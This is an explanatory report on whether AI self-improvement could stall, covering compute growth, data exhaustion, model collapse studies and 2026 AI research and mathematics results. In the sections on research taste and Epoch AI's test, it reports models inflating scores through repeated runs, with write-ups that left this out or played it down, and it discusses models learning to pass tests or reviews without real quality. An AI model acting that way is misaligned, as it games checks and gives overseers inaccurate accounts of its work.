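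The leading developers could do this for a while by taking a larger share of the world's chips, since most AI compute probably goes to other uses. After that, total production would have to speed up, which Epoch AI says would require dramatic economic changes. If spending doubled every year from $1 trillion, it would reach $32 trillion after five years, which is roughly the annual output of the United States. Spending growth will therefore have to slow by the early 2030s unless AI makes the economy grow much faster. Cheaper chips would partly offset the slowdown, because each dollar would buy more computing.

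Data centres also need electricity and permission to build. Local opposition led to the cancellation of at least 20 American data-centre projects in the first three months of 2026. The projects cancelled over three years were worth $85 billion, less than a tenth of what the industry now spends in one year, so cancellations are slowing growth but not yet capping it.

Each of these constraints would make the supply of chips grow more slowly but not shrink, and chips already in data centres would keep working.

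### What slower growth would do to time horizons

In *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025) project that if compute grows half as fast, AI's time horizon, the length of task it can complete, will also grow about half as fast. A time horizon that had doubled every seven months would then double about every 14. The effect is this large because, in their model, compute is used both to train AI and to run the experiments that improve algorithms.

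They checked part of the model on two families of open language models, Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5. Models within each family use the same algorithms but different amounts of training compute. Each doubling of training compute lengthened the time horizon by about 37%, though the gains tapered off slightly among the largest models.

The forecast uses OpenAI's spending projections from September 2025, in which compute grows at roughly its old rate until about 2028 and then more slowly. AI would succeed at month-long tasks 50% of the time in 2033, instead of 2029 on the old trend. It would reach 80% success seven years later than on the old trend. Harder milestones are delayed more because more of the progress towards them comes after the slowdown. The delays would be longer if the tapering among the largest models is real. For week-long tasks at 50% success, the delay would grow from two years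 to seven.

The model can't show whether AI researchers could compensate for slower growth in compute, because it treats experiments as the only input to better algorithms. That assumption rules out a software intelligence explosion. Adding human researchers as an input makes little difference, since halving the growth of compute then cuts the growth of time horizons by about 45% instead of 50%.

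Whitfill and colleagues also used an outdated growth rate, the seven-month doubling time that held from 2019 to 2025, rather than the 131 days measured since 2023. Benjamin Todd estimates that the most powerful models can do tasks that take people 30 to 40 hours. If so, a month of work (about 167 hours) is a little over two doublings away, and at the faster pace AI would reach it in less than a year, before the projected slowdown begins. Slower growth in compute would then mainly delay AI's ability to do tasks that take people many months or years.

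### Restarting progress with better chips

Even if a lack of compute stalled software progress, AI could restart it by helping to make more and better chips. *Three Types of Intelligence Explosion* (Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill, 2025) distinguishes three feedback loops.

| Feedback loop | What AI takes over | Main delay | Chance that the loop accelerates on its own |
|---|---|---|---|
| Software | Research on algorithms and data | About three months to train a new model | 50% |
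| Chip technology | Research and design at chip companies such as Nvidia and TSMC | Months to bring new technology into factories, then up to a year to make as many chips as already exist | 65% |
| Chip production | Building and running chip factories, using robots | Years to build a factory | 80% |

The percentages are very rough judgements and leave out obstacles such as regulation and war. Chip production gets the highest figure because it depends least on new ideas. If robots can build everything needed to make more robots and chips, twice as many robots can build twice as much. Any improvement in the robots would then speed up growth, as long as raw materials did not become too hard to extract.

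New chips would relieve all three shortages, since a company could train larger models, run more experiments and use more AI researchers. They could also make software research productive again, because some methods are worth using only at large scale.

Davidson and colleagues describe a "bumpy" scenario in which software efficiency quickly rises about a thousandfold before its growth slows. The chip loops start later, run slowly at first, and eventually become very fast. AI would probably take over chip research after software research, because chip experiments are physical and much of the knowledge passes from expert to apprentice inside chip companies. Factory work would come last because it needs advanced robots.

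The gap between the software surge and the restart could last years. A decade is long enough for 40 consecutive three-month training runs but only three generations of chip factories, if each generation takes three years. Capability might still rise during the gap, because people would keep making chips as they do now. But the supply chain runs through Taiwan, South Korea, Japan and the Netherlands, so a war or a trade embargo could stop both the ordinary chip supply and the restart.

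## Would AI run out of data without people?

A shortage of new human writing could slow AI progress in some fields, but it would probably not make AI worse. Zdziarski expects AI to run out of data once it has trained on everything people wrote, and then to decline as it trains on its own output. Repeated training on unchecked AI output can badly damage a model, at least in small experiments, but the damage is usually limited if developers keep the human text they already have. Where a computer or an experiment can check the results, AI can produce training data that is better than its usual output.

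### How much text is there?

Researchers at Epoch AI have estimated when training would use up the text people have published online. In *Will we run out of data?*, Villalobos, Ho and colleagues (2022) estimated the amount of text from the number of pages in Google's index, about 250 billion, and the average amount of text on a page. A later version with figures for 2024 put the total at about 510 trillion tokens, with a range from 130 trillion to 2,100 trillion.

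Much of that text is junk, and they judged that developers could train on only 10% to 40% of it without losing much quality. But a model can train on the same page several times, which they estimated was equivalent to having three to five times as much text. Together, these adjustments leave an effective stock of around 400 trillion tokens. The largest training sets held about 10 trillion tokens and were growing 2.4-fold a year, so they would match the stock in a little over four years. The median forecast was 2028, with a range of 2026 to 2032. The date would come about a year earlier if developers trained models on extra text to make them cheaper to run.

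The published numbers don't support Zdziarski's claim that AI has already consumed nearly every human work. Meta trained Llama 3 on 15 trillion tokens, about 3% of the indexed web and between 7% and 29% of the usable part. Some leading companies keep the size of their training sets secret, so they may be much closer to the limit.

"Consumed" is also misleading, because training on a page leaves it intact. When developers reach the end of the stock, their supply of human text stops growing quickly, but they still have all of it. Villalobos and colleagues estimate that text on the web grows by 0% to 10% a year, far more slowly than demand. If everyone stopped writing tomorrow, developers would mainly lose that small yearly addition and news of whatever happened next.

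By December 2026 the forecast window had opened, and METR's review of Anthropic had found no sign that data would become a serious bottleneck within a year. Developers had meanwhile turned to other sources. *It's All Training* (2026), a paper from the AI company PleIAs and several universities, lists digitised books, scientific literature and AI-generated text, and notes that some website owners now try to keep AI companies out. Better methods also get more out of each page. Cunningham and colleagues cite some researchers who think a lack of high-quality data could hold AI back, and others who argue that most algorithmic progress has had the same effect as adding data.

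Villalobos and colleagues calculate that paying ten million people to type for eight hours a day would produce 70 trillion words a year and cost hundreds of billions of dollars. In early 2024, OpenAI's models were already producing 100 billion words a day, about half that rate. AI text is plentiful, so the important question is how learning from it affects a model.

### Copying a bell curve

Model collapse is easiest to see with something much simpler than language. Suppose that people's heights follow a bell curve with an average of 170 cm and a standard deviation (the usual measure of spread) of 10 cm. A very simple "model" learns this curve and passes it on:

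1. Measure 100 people.
2. Fit a bell curve to the 100 heights, using their average and their spread around that average.
3. Throw the measurements away and draw 100 new, imaginary heights from the fitted curve.
4. Fit a new curve to the imaginary heights, and repeat.

The fitted curve is slightly too narrow on average. Its centre is the average of the 100 heights that happened to turn up, and those heights lie a little closer to their own average than to the true one. With n samples, the standard method of fitting, called maximum likelihood, gives:

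expected variance after one round = (n − 1)/n × variance before

Variance is the square of the standard deviation, so it starts at 100. With 100 samples it shrinks by 1% a round, and after 100 rounds it is down to 0.99^100, or about 37% of its original value. The standard deviation has then fallen from 10 cm to about 6 cm. Originally about one person in 740 was taller than two metres. If the centre of the curve stayed at 170 cm, this would fall to about one in 2.8 million. But the centre also shifts a little at random each round, and by round 100 it is typically about 8 cm from where it started, so the model's average height is wrong too.

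The 37% is an average over many runs, raised by a few that happen to keep a lot of their variance. In a typical run, only about 13% of the variance is left.

Dividing by 99 instead of 100 when calculating the variance corrects the 1% bias. The expected variance then stays constant, but a typical run still collapses because random ups and downs do not cancel when they multiply: a 10% rise followed by a 10% fall leaves 99% of the original value. In *Rate of Model Collapse in Recursive Training*, Suresh, Thangaraj and Khandavally (2024) prove that the spread eventually goes to zero with either method.

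How soon this happens depends on the number of samples. With a million samples a round instead of 100, the expected variance takes about a million rounds to fall to 37% of its original value. Suresh and colleagues similarly find that how long a word survives is roughly proportional to how often it occurred in the original text. A word that occurred 1,000 times has at least a 99.99% chance of surviving 100 rounds, while a word that occurred ten times is guaranteed only about a 10% chance. Common knowledge would therefore last a very long time, while rare words, obscure facts and unusual styles would disappear first.

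### The experiment that made collapse famous

In *AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data*, published in *Nature*, Shumailov, Shumaylov and colleagues (2024) took a small language model from Meta, with 125 million parameters, and trained it further on Wikipedia articles. They then had it continue each passage from the articles, which produced an artificial data set of the same size. The next generation of the model was trained on this set and produced another, and so on.

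They measured the damage by perplexity, which is roughly the number of words a model is choosing among at each step, so lower is better. Training on the real articles had cut it from 115 to 34. Later generations, which were not trained on the real articles, did worse. Their text became more predictable but also contained strange errors that the first model would never have made. Given a passage about medieval church towers, the first model continued with more church architecture, while the fifth generation wrote about something that had been translated into more than 100 languages.

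This is less alarming because performance degraded only slightly when Shumailov and colleagues mixed in a random 10% of the original articles at every generation. Even without any original articles, the models didn't keep getting worse. Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025) looked at an earlier version of the experiment in *Position*, a critical review of the research on collapse. Perplexity rose at first, then fell and levelled off at 12.5% to 50% above the first model's. The models' method of generating text may also have exaggerated the loss of variety, since it searched for the most probable continuation, which favours ordinary text.

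### Keeping the old data

A company training a new model still has the books and web pages it used for the last one, so it has little reason to throw all of them away each round. Gerstgrasser, Schaeffer and colleagues (2024) therefore compared the effects of replacing the old data and adding to it in *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?*

They first worked out what should happen in a simple mathematical case, where the model is a linear formula fitted to noisy data. Each new model learns from answers that earlier models gave, with fresh noise added. If new data replace old, every round adds the same amount of error as the first. If data accumulate, the data from round i make up only a fraction 1/i of the pile. Since the error is squared, round i adds only 1/i² as much:

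total error = first-round error × (1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + 1/16 + ...)

This sum never exceeds π²/6, or about 1.64. They also considered an intermediate case, in which developers throw away the old data but compensate with ever larger synthetic datasets. The table shows the error as a multiple of the first model's.

| Round | Replace the old data | Replace them with ever larger sets | Keep everything |
|---|---|---|---|
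| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 5 | 5 | 2.3 | 1.46 |
| 10 | 10 | 2.9 | 1.55 |
| 100 | 100 | 5.2 | 1.63 |

Making more synthetic data slows the damage but doesn't stop it, whereas keeping the old data puts a limit on it.

Gerstgrasser and colleagues then tested this on small language models trained on simple children's stories. The error kept rising when each generation's stories replaced the previous ones, but it stayed level or fell when the stories accumulated. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 had written the "real" stories, so this was not a clean test of human data. A model of molecular shapes gave similar results. A model that drew faces did less well, because its error still rose slowly when data accumulated, and its pictures lost details such as glasses.

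*Model Collapse Is Avoidable Even as Real Data Vanishes* (Turgeman and Tirer, 2026) proves a limit that covers the bell curve example above. If the 100 real measurements stay in the pile and each round's imaginary heights are added to them, the expected variance never drops below 98% of the true value, however many rounds follow.

### Where the results still conflict

A later paper, *When Models Don't Collapse* (Barzilai and Shamir, 2025), extends the reassuring result to a wide class of models, including cases where the real share of the data shrinks towards zero. The proof relies on assumptions about how smoothly the model behaves, which Barzilai and Shamir think neural networks mostly meet, at least approximately. They also construct models that break these assumptions. One learns the real data almost perfectly in the first round but can fail badly in the second, even though the real data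 are still there. Keeping the old data therefore doesn't guarantee that a model will avoid collapse.

A more worrying claim is that even a tiny amount of synthetic data is enough to do harm. *Context Collapse* (2026) describes a proof by Dohmatob and colleagues that as little as 0.1% synthetic data can halt improvement, and *Reviewing Model Collapse and Countermeasures* (2026) also warns that a small share can induce collapse. The proof seems to contradict Gerstgrasser and colleagues because it concerns a different setting. As Barzilai and Shamir explain, Dohmatob and colleagues study a single round of training in which some answers come from a source that is wrong in a consistent way. If one height in every thousand is overstated by a metre, the average will be a millimetre too high however many heights are included. More data then stops helping, which could produce a plateau but would not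 make each generation worse than the last.

Some of the conflict is only about how to define model collapse. Schaeffer and colleagues found eight definitions in 28 papers. In one experiment with face images, the error doubled by the fifth round and then stayed level. The researchers who ran it called this collapse because the model had got worse, but Gerstgrasser and colleagues disagreed because the error had stopped growing.

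Most of these studies also leave out new human data, which the web still provides. Turgeman and Tirer assume that every new batch mixes real and AI-made samples and that nobody can tell them apart. The model still converges on the truth if any fixed share of each batch is real, even 1%, but learning slows down once more than half of each batch is AI-made. In their setting, halving the squared error of the estimated average normally takes twice as much data, but it eventually takes about 32 times as much if 90% of each new batch is AI-made. A web full of AI text could therefore waste a lot of computing power without making models worse, so good tools for detecting AI text would be useful.

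### Stretching human text

AI developers often have a model rewrite human text for use as training data, and they rarely train a model on the raw output of its predecessor. *Demystifying Synthetic Data in LLM Pre-training* (Kang, Ardalani and colleagues, 2025), a study mostly by Meta researchers, compares rewriting with other methods by training over 1,000 language models. In one method, a model rewrote web pages in clearer English or as questions and answers. In another, it wrote new textbook chapters from just a few keywords or an outline.

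With large amounts of data, a mixture of one-third rewritten pages and two-thirds ordinary web text reached the same performance as web text alone five to ten times faster. Training only on rewritten pages was no better than training on web text, but it showed no sign of collapse. Training on the textbooks did show signs of collapse. A model trained only on them did clearly worse than one trained on web text, and a mixture of two-thirds textbooks was also worse than no textbooks. A likely reason is that a rewritten page still contains what a person wrote, while a textbook chapter contains mostly what the model that wrote it had already learned.

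Two other findings suggest that stronger AI may not solve the problem by itself. Larger models did not write better training data than a model with about 8 billion parameters, and projections suggested that larger models trained on synthetic data would tolerate less of it than small ones. But Kang and colleagues tested only one round of training, on models with at most 3 billion parameters.

*It's All Training* goes further and trains small models only on synthetic text. The researchers used AI to expand 58,698 Wikipedia articles, about 80 million tokens, into almost 80 billion tokens of questions, answers and reasoning. A model with about 600 million parameters nearly matched Qwen3-0.6B, a well-known model of similar size, on open-ended questions after training on less than an eightieth as much text. It also scored more than ten points higher than an otherwise identical model trained on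 all of English Wikipedia.

This shows that a developer can get much more out of a page, but not that AI can do without people. People wrote the articles and much of the material that the larger AI systems had learned from before they helped to expand them. The resulting models were weak on questions that need broad knowledge of the web. The researchers also ran into a small version of collapse. When they asked a single large model to write all the questions, it kept using the same few phrasings, even with varied instructions. To get enough variety, they had to specify the type of question, its difficulty and the kind of person asking it.

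### Data that something else has checked

All the collapse results so far concern models trained on their own output, correct or not. The situation changes if something outside the model selects which outputs to keep.

Suppose a model solves a certain kind of programming problem 20% of the time. If its successor is trained to imitate 1,000 of its attempts, 800 of the examples will be wrong, and there is no reason to expect the successor to do better. If a computer first runs all 1,000 programs and keeps only the 200 that work, every example will be right. The successor might then solve 40% of the problems, and some harder ones that the first model could not solve. Running the programs adds information about which attempts worked, which was not in the model or in any human example, so repeating this process can produce models that solve problems neither the original model nor the human examples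 solved.

A developer can turn computing power into data as long as the model sometimes succeeds. If its chance of success on each attempt is one in a thousand, 1,000 attempts give it a 63% chance of at least one success, but extra attempts don't help if the chance is zero.

Games are the clearest example of AI producing its own training data. DeepMind's program AlphaZero learned by playing against itself, and the rules of the game determined who had won, so it didn't need records of human games. Because its opponent improved whenever it did, it never ran out of suitable practice.

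Mathematics has almost as good a check. A proof checker is a program that tests whether each step of a formal proof follows from the earlier ones, so it will accept a valid proof that no person has thought of. It cannot determine whether the theorem is interesting or whether the formal statement means what the mathematician intended. Villalobos and colleagues also mention AlphaGeometry, which learned to solve geometry problems from synthetic data alone.

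Tests for computer code are weaker because they cover only some of the ways a program can go wrong. A model that learns from tests may learn to pass them without doing the job properly.

Laboratory experiments and practical use provide the broadest check, since they can show that an idea is false even when every expert believes it. Villalobos and colleagues think AI will probably need to learn from the real world at some point if it is to surpass human knowledge of it. They count experiments, sensor observations and users' messages as ways to do this. Those messages are a continuing source of human data that doesn't depend on anyone writing books. But extra chips would speed up real-world learning much less than they speed up practice at chess, because they can't make a chemical reaction or a clinical trial run faster.

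*Statistical Analysis of Synthetic Data with Verification* (2026) cites experiments in which synthetic data that had passed a check were much more useful than unchecked data. In some settings, the checked data were also more useful than the full set of human-written data.

However, the result depends on the quality of the checker. *Escaping Model Collapse via Synthetic Data Verification* (2025) finds that checking brings quick gains, but that after many rounds the model ends up matching the checker's standard of what is correct. A biased checker will therefore steer the model away from the truth. This is a minor problem when the checker is a set of logical rules, but a serious one when it is another language model with the same blind spots.

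### Work that is hard to check

Software can't check a novel, a business strategy or a choice of research question the way it can check a proof. The results may take years to arrive, and luck or other people's actions may explain them. Developers can ask people or another model to rate the output. Rating is often easier than writing, so a model can improve this way until the raters can no longer tell good work from slightly better work, after which it would learn to please them.

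The argument that AI depends on people is strongest in these fields. Whether it matters depends on how far skills carry over from work that computers can check to work that they can't. There is some reason to think they do. A 2023 study by Muennighoff and others, cited by Villalobos and colleagues, found that repeating text and adding computer code could make up for losing as much as 75% of a language model's training text. So training on code can help with ordinary language. But people wrote that code, and the result doesn't show that practice on programming tests would make a model better at writing novels.

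However, Epoch AI found the recent acceleration mainly in programming and mathematics, which is what one would expect if gains spread only partly to other fields. The gains might instead be spreading with a delay.

If they did not spread at all, AI could become far better than people at mathematics and programming but level off near human level in fiction or politics. AI research would not necessarily level off too, because it depends mostly on the narrow capabilities that Cunningham and colleagues distinguish from broad ones.

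### Does the predicted drop follow?

Zdziarski's predicted "hallucination of a hallucination" fairly describes what happens to the bell curve when each round uses only the output of the last. For AI to decline this way, developers would have to delete or ignore the human text they hold, train on unchecked AI output for many generations, and keep releasing the results instead of going back to their older, better models. A shortage of new human work wouldn't cause that decline by itself.

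A plateau is easier to imagine. It would happen in a field where developers had used all the good human text, better methods could not get more out of it, nothing could check the model's output more reliably than the model itself, and skills from other fields did not help. Some kinds of creative writing may turn out to be like this.

His fear of a blander culture has better support than his prediction about performance. Schaeffer and colleagues dismiss the most catastrophic forecasts but still expect models to lose some of the rare parts of human writing. They don't know how much will be lost or how fast. A model could lose many of those parts and still improve at nearly everything developers measure.

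The argument is weakest for a system that has already passed the singularity. Such a system could set itself problems, test its own proofs and programs, and run experiments, just as people did to produce the knowledge that AI now learns from. It might still run short of good ideas about what to try, but more human text would not necessarily fix that.

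## Does AI research still need human ideas?

As of late 2026, people still make many of the most important choices in AI research, such as which questions to ask and when to abandon an approach. But it has become hard to argue that machines can't have new ideas. Zdziarski's claim assumes that machines only recombine ideas that people originate. The best evidence for this assumption comes from some research projects in which AI agents did all the engineering and still produced nothing worth publishing. The best evidence against it comes from mathematics and computer science, where AI has proved statements that experts had failed to prove for decades and disproved one that most experts believed.

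### Two rejected papers

Most tests of AI research ask an agent to improve a score. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) tried something closer to a researcher's real job. They took the central questions of two papers submitted to NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, but not yet public, so an agent couldn't look up the answers. One question was how to describe and control the personas that language models take on. The other was how to tell when the tables of data a model receives no longer resemble the ones it learned from.

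Agents running Claude Opus 4.8 had six days to write a paper on each question, with $3,000 of model credits and further credits for GPUs, the chips that run experiments. The original authors, who had spent months on the same questions, then reviewed the results as they would conference submissions. On a scale from 1 to 6, they gave the persona paper a 2 and the other paper a 1, both clear rejections.

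The agents had no trouble with the engineering. They surveyed the literature, repaired crashing machines and ran hundreds of experiments. Before the experiment, nine of the eleven collaborators who answered a question on this had expected the agents to get stuck on errors they couldn't fix. The agents' initial ideas were also reasonable, and similar to the original authors' first ideas.

The agents went wrong when those ideas ran into difficulty. The persona agent had set aside 42 hours for exploration but settled on a method after five. The other agent tried six approaches and rejected them all within 14 hours, mostly on small or artificial datasets. With more than 100 hours left, it began writing a paper arguing that no such method could exist, which its reviewer called "a huge leap". Both agents repeatedly asked AI reviewers for criticism. The reviewers raised many of the objections that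 the human experts later raised, but the agents responded by adding caveats. They finished with more than half of their model credits unspent, and their papers exceeded the conference's nine-page limit.

Kirgis and colleagues call this a lack of judgement and creativity, though some of them think the agents had simply stuck to an early belief. Two years earlier, the researchers who spoke to Epoch AI for *Automation of AI R&D* (Owen, 2024) had predicted a similar pattern, with AI taking over engineering more easily than the generation of ideas.

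The evidence is thin, as Kirgis and colleagues acknowledge. They tested only two questions, the reviewers knew that AI had written the papers, and several leaders of the project were already known for doubting that runaway self-improvement is near. The agents also had to hand in a paper, so they couldn't just report that they had failed. A second attempt at the data question, using GPT-5.6 Sol and different software to manage the agent, had most of the same faults. It improved on the first attempt by finding and using a dataset with real-world shifts, but it mismanaged its budget in a new way, spending the whole $3,000 in just over two days with nearly 100 hours left.

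### Reinventing a known method

Epoch AI's test had a clearer measure of success. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes how Epoch AI asked models to invent a training method as good as Self-Distillation Policy Optimization (SDPO), in which a model teaches itself from its earlier mistakes. SDPO was published too recently for GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5 to have learned about it. Each model had 3,000 hours of GPU time and a strong older method to beat, but no internet access.

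On a generous reading, Sol's method achieved 35% of SDPO's improvement. After Owen and Bye adjusted for its slower training and excluded gains due to luck, the figure fell to 15%, and even that seems to have come from copying earlier methods. Owen's full report puts Fable 5 at 2%, effectively no improvement.

The luck came from repeating almost the same training run many times. If a useless method's score varies at random between runs, the best of ten runs will on average be about 1.5 standard deviations above the method's true level. Both models' reasoning included the point that the repeats would inflate their scores, but Sol's write-up left the repeats out and Fable's mentioned them only in passing.

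Follow-up tests complicate this apparently strong support for Zdziarski. GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.1, which came out later, had apparently memorised SDPO during training. They didn't need to invent anything, but they still fell short of the original result. Fable 5 also fell short when it was given the paper's full text. A shortage of original ideas can't explain why a model fails when it already has the idea. At least part of the problem was carrying out the idea, which requires getting many small decisions right and persisting through bad experiments. Fable 5.1 gave up after a few.

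Fable 5 may also have been an unfair choice. According to Kirgis and colleagues, Anthropic deliberately limited its abilities in frontier AI research.

### Frey's weakest link

Carl Benedikt Frey, who studies AI and work at the University of Oxford, argues that AI would still depend on human ideas even if models became much better. In the Taipei Times in March 2026, he grants for the sake of argument that future systems could produce genuinely novel solutions, but he still rejects Good's conclusion that the first such machine would be the last invention people need to make.

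Frey compares discovery to a chain that is only as strong as its weakest link. In 1986 the space shuttle Challenger broke apart because a rubber seal failed in the cold, although its engines and software were excellent. Similarly, an AI could design a drug in an afternoon, but the drug helps nobody until someone runs the clinical trials, obtains approval and manufactures it. As AI takes over the early steps, people move to the remaining ones.

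Those links often depend on knowledge that nobody has written down. Delegations from Italy, Germany and the Soviet Union travelled to Henry Ford's factories because no blueprint explained how the work fitted together. Competitors later had the same difficulty copying Toyota. An AI that learns from documents would miss this knowledge. Frey doubts that companies could collect it with cameras and microphones, because workers might not cooperate and European privacy law would make recording them difficult.

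Most of this concerns the steps between a discovery and a useful product. AI software requires few of them, because a company can use a better training method on the chips it already has, without a clinical trial or a new factory. Chip-making requires many more. Frey's argument is therefore a good reason to expect uneven progress, the kind that can end a growth spurt, but a weaker reason to expect AI research itself to run out of ideas.

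Zdziarski also argues that for people to become unnecessary, a machine would have to outperform people *using* that machine. His example is Go, where programs had been far better than any human for years when researchers showed in 2023 that an amateur could beat the best of them by steering the game into unusual positions. A computer program had found this weakness first. If people and machines have different weaknesses, a team can do better than either. But Zdziarski's argument requires the machine to stop making discoveries without people, and even if the team is better, the machine could continue alone, perhaps more slowly.

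### From looking up answers to finding them

Until recently, AI's record in mathematics supported the view that AI research still needs human ideas. In October 2025, an OpenAI manager announced that GPT-5 had solved ten open problems posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős. SoylentNews reports that GPT-5 had only found published solutions that the keeper of the problem list had missed. By early 2026, AI was solving some Erdős problems itself. However, *An apple picking model for AI R&D*, a forum post about Cunningham and Shetty's model, quotes the mathematician Terence Tao as saying that AI was "knocking off the easiest of the problems".

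By the autumn, that description was no longer accurate. One of the problems solved was the Exponential Time Hypothesis, which concerns a puzzle called 3-SAT. Each puzzle is a list of conditions on yes-or-no variables, with three variables in each condition, and the task is to decide whether any set of answers meets every condition. With 100 variables there are 2^100 possible sets of answers, or about 10^30. Faster methods than trying them all have existed for a long time, but under the hypothesis, every method would need at least about c^n steps on the hardest puzzles with n variables, for some fixed number c above 1.

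OpenAI's model found an algorithm whose running time eventually falls below c^n for every c above 1. UA.News' *OpenAI presents three claimed scientific results* adds that the algorithm counts all the solutions rather than just deciding whether one exists, and that it works for conditions of any fixed length. According to Enter.co's *OpenAI dice que su IA refutó la Hipótesis del Tiempo Exponencial*, the model had the proof on 16 October, and the proof checker Lean confirmed it the next day. Anthropic published its own refutation at the same time and reported that its model had found the core algorithm with no human input.

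People posed the problem, built the models and then worked to explain the proof. Russell Impagliazzo and Ramamohan Paturi, who proposed the hypothesis around 25 years ago, are leading a review of the proof with Ryan Williams, a long-standing sceptic of the hypothesis. Other researchers posted simpler proofs within days. In AFP's *Shock, vindication, regret*, Impagliazzo said he would have much preferred a human discoverer who could explain their thinking.

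This case counts against the view that a language model can only give back what people wrote. Hundreds of studies had relied on the hypothesis, so a system that repeated the prevailing view in its training data would have produced the answer that no such algorithm exists.

### A counterexample and a quantum conjecture

The Jacobian conjecture is about rules that turn one list of numbers into another of the same length, using only addition and multiplication. The Jacobian determinant measures how much such a rule stretches space around each point. The conjecture was that if this determinant has the same non-zero value everywhere, another rule of the same kind can undo the first.

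By July 2026, Anthropic's Fable had helped to find a counterexample showing that the Jacobian conjecture is false in three or more dimensions. RBC-Ukraine's *150-річна загадка на мільйон доларів* credits the result to a team at the company. Checking a counterexample like this takes two calculations, one to confirm that the determinant is constant and one to confirm that two different inputs give the same output, so the rule can't be undone. Tao, in *A digestion of the Jacobian conjecture counterexample* (2026), noted that this one was extremely quick to verify but highly unlikely to turn up in a brute-force search. Three polynomials of degree six in three variables have 252 coefficients between them, so even if each coefficient could only be −1, 0 or 1, a search would have more than 10^120 rules to try.

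The division of labour is best documented for the Aaronson–Ambainis conjecture, which had been open since 2008. It implies that a quantum computer usually can't answer yes-or-no questions about random data with exponentially fewer looks at the data than an ordinary computer needs. Aaronson and Ambainis had restated it as a claim about polynomials. If the value of a fairly simple polynomial varies enough, at least one variable must have a large influence on it.

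David Turturean, a recent MIT graduate at the start-up Physical Superintelligence, built a research system around an unreleased Anthropic model and gave it the problem. The system produced a complete proof on its third day and later improved the result twice. Infobae's *Una startup dice que una IA inédita de Anthropic resolvió un problema* (2026) reports that AI models produced the mathematical statements, the first draft of the paper and the Lean code. Turturean reviewed the paper and takes responsibility for its correctness. A human also has to confirm that the Lean statement matches the conjecture.

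The proof builds on earlier work by Shachar Lovett, Jiapeng Zhang and David Reimer. The machine's key addition was a new inequality, which it derived by pairing up strings of zeros and ones in a special way, according to Root.cz's *Důkaz významné matematické domněnky o kvantových počítačích nalezen s pomocí AI* (2026). Four Stanford researchers, who had proved a special case in August, then worked out a detailed explanation. According to 72news.ru (2026), they described the proof as combining known ideas in a completely new and more complicated way, and Lovett said it contained techniques that other mathematicians could use. UA.News' *AI at PSI helped solve an 18-year quantum computing problem* reports that Scott Aaronson, who co-proposed the conjecture, considers the proof correct but doesn't fully understand it.

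### Is recombining different from originating?

Most human mathematics also consists of "weaving known ideas together," so the phrase concedes little to Zdziarski. Henry Yuen, in *On OpenAI and Quantum Parallel Repetition*, gives a similar account of an OpenAI proof in his own field. In 2016 he showed that a certain quantity shrinks at a polynomial rate, and he had always meant to show that it shrinks exponentially. The OpenAI proof starts where his paper stopped and goes beyond the limits of his strategy, which would be considered more than recombination if a graduate student had done it.

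The claim that AI only recombines existing ideas needs a meaning of "recombine" that applies to machines but not to people. In a broad sense, people only recombine too, since every proof combines axioms and earlier results. In a narrow sense, recombining is what the hologram girl in *Pixel Perfect* does when she stitches together lines from other people's songs. The claim would be interesting in that sense, but a machine limited to such stitching could hardly have refuted the Exponential Time Hypothesis.

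How easily someone can check an attempt explains the results of 2026 better than originality does.

| Task | How to check an attempt | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Refute the Jacobian conjecture | Do two calculations | Refuted |
| Prove the Aaronson–Ambainis conjecture | Run Lean | Proved |
| Match a human training method | Train models with it, and allow for luck | 15% and 2% of the human gain |
| Answer an open-ended AI question | Ask experts to read the paper | Two rejections |

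The third row shows that a score alone is not enough. Epoch AI's models had a score to improve, but each measurement used GPU time and contained random noise, which the models exploited. A proof checker uses little compute and gives an exact answer at every step, so a model can reliably discard thousands of bad ideas. Such checks also let developers train models on their own successes in mathematics.

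The comparison is imperfect because newer models, some of them unreleased, found the proofs, and they may have used far more computing power than a few thousand dollars buys. Yuen had tried GPT-5.5 on his problem about a month earlier and got little out of it, so the choice of model matters. Companies also announce the problems their models solve but rarely list the failures.

### Research taste

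"Research taste" is researchers' term for the ability to judge which questions and experiments are worth pursuing. It includes noticing that a surprising result is probably a bug, that a dataset is too small to settle anything, or that a correct answer would interest nobody. The agents in Kirgis and colleagues' study had the engineering skills they needed but lacked much of this judgement.

Taste matters more when tests are expensive. Suppose one idea in 100 works, so finding a good one takes 100 tests on average. A researcher with better taste, whose ideas work one time in ten, needs only ten. If a test costs $1, this saves $90 per good idea, and it may be easier to just try everything. If a test is a $1 million training run, it saves $90 million.

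In mathematics, AI can now try many ideas with fairly little human help. RBC-Ukraine reports that in August 2026, an Anthropic employee with no special mathematical training told a model to try to prove the Riemann hypothesis, the most famous open problem about prime numbers. The model spent a day and a half on 650 different ideas, using 60 subagents. It didn't prove the hypothesis, but two of the company's mathematicians confirmed the results it did obtain. Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, had worked with Claude for months before releasing their proof in November as part of 17 million lines of Lean code. In the Associated Press's *Anthropic worker claims to have solved a Holy Grail of math problems* (2026), he says Claude "far outpaced" him near the finish. This suggests his guidance mattered more at the start, but he hasn't published a way to measure it.

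Little public evidence exists on how to train taste. In an experiment by Kirgis and colleagues, instructions alone didn't supply it. After seeing agents commit too early in trial runs, the researchers told the next agents not to start writing for 48 hours unless a second agent judged the exploration sufficient, but they still committed too early. The researchers also asked Fable 5 to study the failed trial runs and improve the agents' setup. It made sweeping changes based on a single example, the same mistake it was supposed to fix. Letting the model reason longer before acting helped with the writing and the literature review, but not with the main faults.

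A more promising route is to train agents using AI reviewers, which were better at criticising the papers than the agents were at writing them. If an AI reviewer could reliably recognise good research, developers could reward agents for work it approved, much as they now reward code that passes its tests. The agents' own reviewer never recommended acceptance in fifteen rounds, but both papers were bad, so a reviewer that rejects everything would have been right about both. Testing whether AI reviewers can tell good papers from bad would require giving them some good papers too. One outside review tool did recommend accepting early drafts, and an agent trained to satisfy that tool would probably learn to write bad papers that pass its review.

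Human experts could give the grades instead. A thousand projects like these two would cost up to $3 million in model credits, which a leading AI company could easily afford. But each review took an expert days, and very few people know any given question well enough to grade work on it. This makes taste slower and more expensive to train than programming. People also learn taste from slow, scarce expert feedback, but they need far fewer than a thousand projects.

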